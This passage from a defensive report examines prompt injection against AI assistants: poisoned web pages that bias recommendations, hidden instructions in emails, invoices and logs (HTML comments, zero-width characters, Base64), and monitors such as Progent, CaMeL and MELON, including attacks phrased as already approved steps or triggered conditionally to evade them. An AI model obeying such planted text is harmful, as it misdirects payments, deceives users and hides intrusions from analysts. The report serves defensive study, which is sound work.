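| Defence | Attacker's product recommended under attack | Best product recommended without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Detector for planted instructions | 20.0% | 100% |
| Prompt to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Tagging of evidence that depends on one site | 15.0% | 100% |

The instruction detector flagged none of the attacker's pages. The prompt to cross-check helped mainly by making the agent more cautious, and the agent recommended nothing in 12.5% of runs without an attack. The tags marked pages the agent had found by searching for a concept that only one site had mentioned. When the attacker mentioned the measurement on a second site, tagging reduced the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

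Counting sites is a poor way to test whether sources are independent, because one person can own several domains and ten articles written from one prompt can look like ten opinions. A better test would check who runs each site, when it first appeared and where its information came from. These facts are harder to fake than wording, but also harder for an assistant to find out.

### Who decides what is balanced

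Wu and Saxena measure bias as a change from what the system would have retrieved without the attack, which, they point out, requires no agreement about what a neutral answer is. In their main experiment, this baseline came from Wikipedia's editors and a retriever. But a deployer has no attack-free copy of the web to compare with, and the web may have been lopsided before any attack.

A filter that measures balance directly needs a rule for how much of an answer each view should get, and each obvious rule has a weakness. Suppose that 95 pages say a vaccine is safe and five express doubt. An even split gives the five pages half the answer, and an attacker could get the same share with only one page. A proportional split gives them 5%, but an attacker who publishes 95 more doubtful pages raises their share to 51%. In the HPV example, a test that required both sides would have passed the manipulated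 answer and rejected the normal one, which reports only that the vaccine is safe.

Weighting pages by the quality of their evidence avoids both problems, but someone has to judge that quality. Medical authorities can judge it for vaccine safety. For a camera, the buyer decides whether battery life matters more than the lens. On a question such as carbon regulation, people disagree about values as well as facts, and no authority can settle what share each side deserves. In practice the deployer decides, even if only by default, when it chooses the sources and the ranking method.

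Another remedy is to run a second search for the strongest arguments against the first answer and reserve places for its results. This might bring back passages that the attacker has crowded out. The shifted answers show that telling the model to be critical isn't enough, because an instruction can't restore those passages. The nearest method in Wu and Saxena's test, SMART, reduced the shift by about 40%. A separate search could do better, but it has the same problem as an even split, and an attacker could publish weak versions of the opposing arguments for it to find.

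### Persuasion and manipulation

People who publish one-sided but true material are usually doing nothing wrong. Advertisers, campaigners and lawyers do it openly. Luo and colleagues describe a continuum from legitimate optimisation for AI systems to malicious manipulation.

Yu and colleagues classify a listing by whether its text informs a buyer or tries to "win an argument with the ranker". A language model scores the text for five persuasive devices, such as false urgency and attacks on competitors, without judging whether the claims are true. On product listings and web pages together, this method caught 89.6% of one type of attack and 96.2% of another, and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On web pages alone, it caught only 50.0% and 77.1%. It also failed on attacks that raised a listing's rank without arguing. Style is at best an indication of dishonesty, because an honest seller can argue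 forcefully and a dishonest one can write in a neutral tone.

Wu and Saxena's description of the threat as "covert" and "unauthorized" is more useful because it concerns conduct. A campaign group that publishes a one-sided article under its own name is persuading, and readers can take its interests into account. The group is manipulating readers if it publishes ten articles under ten invented names, or has bots pose as ordinary customers, because readers then misjudge how many people hold the view and why. By this standard, the hidden instructions in the camera test were also manipulation, since readers of the page could not see them.

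Even without an attacker, an assistant can present open advocacy as its own assessment if it merges the campaign group's signed article into a summary and drops the group's name.

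## What deployers can control and what they can promise

A deployer controls which tools the assistant can use, which text the model reads and which parts of the screen the model writes. It can't check every belief a user might form from an answer, but none of these controls requires judging whether a sentence is deceptive. The best-developed controls apply to the assistant's actions.

### Stopping a payment with a rule

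Suppose an employee asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains hidden instructions to send the money to a different account. The model can only send a payment tool a request with an account number and an amount, and a separate program called a *monitor* checks that request first. The monitor applies rules the company wrote in advance, such as "pay only accounts in the supplier register" and "pay no more than £1,000 without approval", and passes the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. Even if the hidden instructions have completely misled the model, the monitor still refuses the payment. A similar rule can restrict outgoing messages to addresses inside the company.

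Narisetty and colleagues compare these designs with the reference monitor, which Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Every request must pass through the monitor, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy is a list of harmful actions, and such a monitor observes every action and can stop each one, it prevents every action on the list and interferes with nothing else. But the result depends on the list, and a £900 payment to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived breaks neither of the rules above.

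Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, an open-source defence that checks each tool request against a set of rules. Their agent was a small open model that did simulated banking, workplace chat and office tasks. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack for the only part of Progent run by a language model, which updates the rules. This attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, and it succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. The researchers concede that the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack.

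Progent also made the agent less useful. The share of tasks it completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The extra calls came from generating and updating the rules, so a company with a few handwritten rules would probably need far fewer.

### Why the monitor doesn't check the answer

The user asked for a summary, so displaying one is permitted whatever it contains. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading text among the harms that these designs leave open, and note that the designers of CaMeL, one of the strictest, explicitly exclude it from their goals. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor that treated displaying an answer as an action to approve would have to decide whether the text is forbidden before delivering it, which is the same problem an output filter faces.

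Chang and colleagues' category of content-only manipulation covers changes to the assistant's answer, but also any other attack that keeps its planned actions and changes their content, such as sending an expected payment to the wrong account. They contrast it with *tool-selection manipulation*, which adds, removes or reorders actions. The table applies the distinction to three attacks on an assistant that handles invoices.

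| Effect of the planted text | Rule on which tools may run | Rule on what goes into a tool | Answer compared with the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays an invoice it should only summarise | Catches it | Catches it only if the payment breaks a rule | Doesn't apply |
| The assistant pays the right invoice into the wrong account | Misses it | Catches it if the company has a supplier register | Doesn't apply |
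| The assistant reports $50 for a $500 invoice | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

Chang and colleagues also tested several defences against their 40 rewritten attacks, seven of which had succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.6 Luna. Eight succeeded against MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares its behaviour in the two runs. MELON probably missed them because the attacks took effect only under a condition, which the masked request may not have met. Three attacks succeeded against a small classifier, and three against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the classifier.

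CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions, let only one attack through, but this is weak evidence that it protects summaries. The attacks could target either the answer or the input to a tool. The agent also completed only 27.5% of its tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it produced nothing useful. With 40 cases, the difference between one successful attack and three could also be chance.

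### What OpenAI and Google leave to the user

OpenAI aims to limit the damage that a successful manipulation can do. It compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages instead of relying on the employee to spot every lie. OpenAI looks for a *source*, a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A control on the sink still works if nobody notices the manipulation.

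OpenAI's Safe Url feature is a control of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a separate crawler records public web addresses without access to users' conversations. If the address an agent wants to open is in that record, it was probably not constructed to carry a user's secrets, and the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but found that these sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and that frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

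A deceptive answer has a source (the content that misleads the model) but no sink (a risky action) that OpenAI can guard, because the harm begins when the user believes the answer. OpenAI acknowledges on a help page about links that a third party may lie to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT asks users to approve certain links. That approval covers the information a link would transmit, so users still have to judge whether what ChatGPT wrote about the page is true.

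Gavish describes a cycle in which Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, reproduces each one and generates variants. Google uses some of the variants to retrain its classifiers and others to test them, running simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail with and without each defence. This is a sound way to measure whether a change helps, but the test attacks are variants of attacks Google already knows about. The post doesn't give the resulting success rates.

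Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* covers the newer Gemini agents, which can browse and run code. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses these agents can open, "because no detector catches every injection attempt". Another agent evaluates proposed actions and should ask the user before high-impact ones. These layers mainly protect data and actions. When Gemini leaves a suspicious email out of a summary, according to Google, the user sees the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". The notice doesn't identify the email, so the user has to look through the inbox to find out what was left out.

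For misleading text that gets past these checks, Google advises users to be careful with unknown senders and to report responses that are inaccurate or feel unsafe. Users can report a deceptive answer only after noticing it, so reporting misses the ones they believe.

### Measures that don't require recognising deception

A deployer can go further by changing how the assistant handles text. Each of the following measures would work the same way on honest and malicious emails, and takes something away from honest users.

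The easiest control for deployers is to remove hidden text before the model reads it. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can be hijacked to display fake email summaries* gives companies the same advice that Figueroa gave AI providers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda often found instructions in HTML comments, invisibly styled text, zero-width characters and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Base64 needs separate treatment because an encoded string can be visible on the page but unreadable to a person. Removing hidden text also removes image descriptions meant for screen readers, so blind users get summaries without them.

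A second measure, prompted by the fake alert in Gemini's summaries, is to bar the summary feature from issuing security notices. A word filter can't enforce this, so the deployer would have to use the layout. Google already displays its real notices in a yellow banner, apart from the generated text. A deployer could reserve a banner like this for its security system and put a permanent label on the summary panel that reads, "This panel summarises messages. It never reports on the security of your account." The model could still write a false warning, but the label next to it would contradict it. This only works if users read the label, and it makes summaries of genuine bank alerts less useful, because the recipient has to open the message to act on it.

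Software can also copy important values straight from the source, as in the earlier example of a price printed from an invoice field. Someone has to build the copying step for each type of document, and many documents have no fixed fields. An attacker can also write an invoice with two totals, so the software should show an error when it finds more than one possible value.

For questions with serious consequences, the deployer can keep untrusted content out of the answer entirely. An assistant asked "Which account do we use for this supplier?" would consult only the supplier register and ignore the inbox. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this depends on correctly labelling the source of each piece of text. One system they describe treats unlabelled text as trusted. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's mailbox gets the colleague's label. Excluding untrusted content also rules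 out some ordinary requests, such as "Read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", where the untrusted email has to determine the action. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of approving requests and that an attacker can try to deceive the approver.

The last measure is to check what the user does next. Amer and colleagues note that when the harm lies in a reader's later action, a monitor that observes that action can be exact again. For example, Barracuda's invoice email tried to make an assistant list a change of payment details as a priority, and Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes. A company could freeze any supplier account whose details have changed until an employee has called the supplier on the number already on file. This would stop the fraud whether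 the employee believed the summary, the email or a phone call. Genuine changes would take longer, and someone would have to make the calls.

This last control can't work if the user's next step happens outside the company's systems, such as calling a fake support line from a private phone. It also can't help with false reassurance, which succeeds when the reader does nothing.

### Stating an error rate, a use and an attacker

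A company that sells or runs an output filter also has to describe it. Because no filter can exactly enforce every rule about meaning, Amer and colleagues advise against requirements such as "the system must never output misleading text". They recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specific pattern of use and a specific attacker. Both matter because the same filter can be accurate on newsletters but poor on security notices, and a filter that stops every attack in a public collection may fail against someone who can test new wording on it.

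The miss rate has to come from a test, and the size of the test limits what the company can claim. Suppose a classifier catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still get a perfect result with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. This bound covers only attacks like those in the test, chosen independently of the classifier. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a message until it passes, no matter how many fixed cases the test includes.

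Amer and colleagues also want an assurance to separate proven claims from measured results, describe known exclusions, and identify who can respond to complaints. They add that a cautious filter can cause harm by withholding a warning the user needed, so the assurance should cover what the filter removes. Chang and colleagues have a similar checklist for developers of defences, which covers what information the defence needs, where in the system it acts, which kinds of attack its developers tested, and which they consider out of scope.

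Here is how a company might describe a pattern filter on email summaries, with invented test results:

> Before we show a summary, we remove every phone number and web address written in the formats listed on this page, and we add a button that opens the original message. In our latest test, this removed a genuine contact detail from 600 of 10,000 ordinary summaries. The filter does not check whether a summary is true. It will not stop a false warning or a one-sided assessment written in ordinary words, or a summary that leaves out a fact. You can report mistakes to our security team, which reviews reports every week and can switch summaries off.

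The first sentence is a guarantee the company can keep, because a program can find every string that fits a listed format. It covers only listed formats, so EchoLeak's link notation, which Microsoft's rule missed, would have broken a promise to remove "all links" but not this one. The second sentence gives a measurement and describes how the filter hinders honest users. The next two are there so that readers don't treat a clean-looking summary as a verified one.

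A deployer would be overclaiming if it told users, "Our output filter protects you from prompt injection and misleading AI answers," when the filter only searches for phone numbers and links. The claim may do harm, because a user who believes it has one more reason to trust a false warning that gets through.

OpenAI's description of Safe Url is close to the model claim. It states one aim, to prevent an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address it loads, and lists what the feature doesn't guarantee, including that a page's content is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions. "Guarantee" may still be a little strong for the aim, because OpenAI argues only that an already public address is "much less likely" to contain private data. In principle, an attacker could publish a page for each possible answer to a question and learn the answer from which page the agent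 opens.

### Choosing checks for two assistants

A company might use one assistant to summarise 200,000 emails a day and a second to summarise logs for its small security team. Both assistants read text that outsiders wrote, but they need different checks.

| Control | Email summariser | Security-log assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Only what the email visibly displays | The full log entries |
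| Pattern filter | Removes phone numbers and links | None |
| Values copied by software | Sender's address; payee, amount and due date of invoices | Counts of failed logins, new administrator accounts and large outgoing transfers |
| Fidelity check | Messages about payments or accounts | Every summary |
| Limits on actions | Can't send mail or change payment details | Can't close an alert |

In the email summariser, the pattern filter is worth using because it removes the attacker's easiest way to reach the victim, and the user can still open the message to find a genuine number. The company doesn't filter for urgent words because that would mostly flag real notices. A fidelity check on every summary would raise too many false alarms. Even at the 3.2% false-alarm rate of the more lenient checkers, 200,000 summaries a day would produce 6,400 false alarms. If 2% of messages concern payments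 or accounts, checking only those would reduce the number to 128. Software can select them with a broad list of words, since a wrong match only leads to an unnecessary check.

The remaining risk is that a supplier's hijacked account sends a message that visibly states new bank details. The summary of that message would pass every check in the table, so only the call to the number on file would stop the payment.

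The log assistant can't handle hidden text the same way. A log has no separate visible version, and the fields an outsider can write to, such as the requested address, often contain the evidence of the attack. The company therefore leaves them in and has ordinary software search the same log for the listed events. That software prints its counts above the summary, where no planted instruction can change them. If the counts show 300 failed logins and the summary describes a quiet night, the analyst has a reason to open the log.

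The fidelity check should compare the source address in a summary with the log's source-address field, which the server fills in itself. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, planted text made the summaries report a false source address. A check that only searches the whole log for that address could pass it, because the attacker's text may have put it there.

Barring the assistant from closing alerts sacrifices the most usefulness, since the company may have bought it to save analysts' time. The company could instead let it close low-risk alerts and have people review a random 5% of them. A single wrongly closed alert would then have a 5% chance of review, so an attacker who needs only one would usually escape review. If an intrusion produced 20 wrongly closed alerts, there would be a 64% chance that a person reviews at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

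The company can promise that this assistant's printed counts include every event that fits the company's published search rules, but not that a summary mentions every attack. For example, an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password and copies a few files wouldn't appear in any of the counts.
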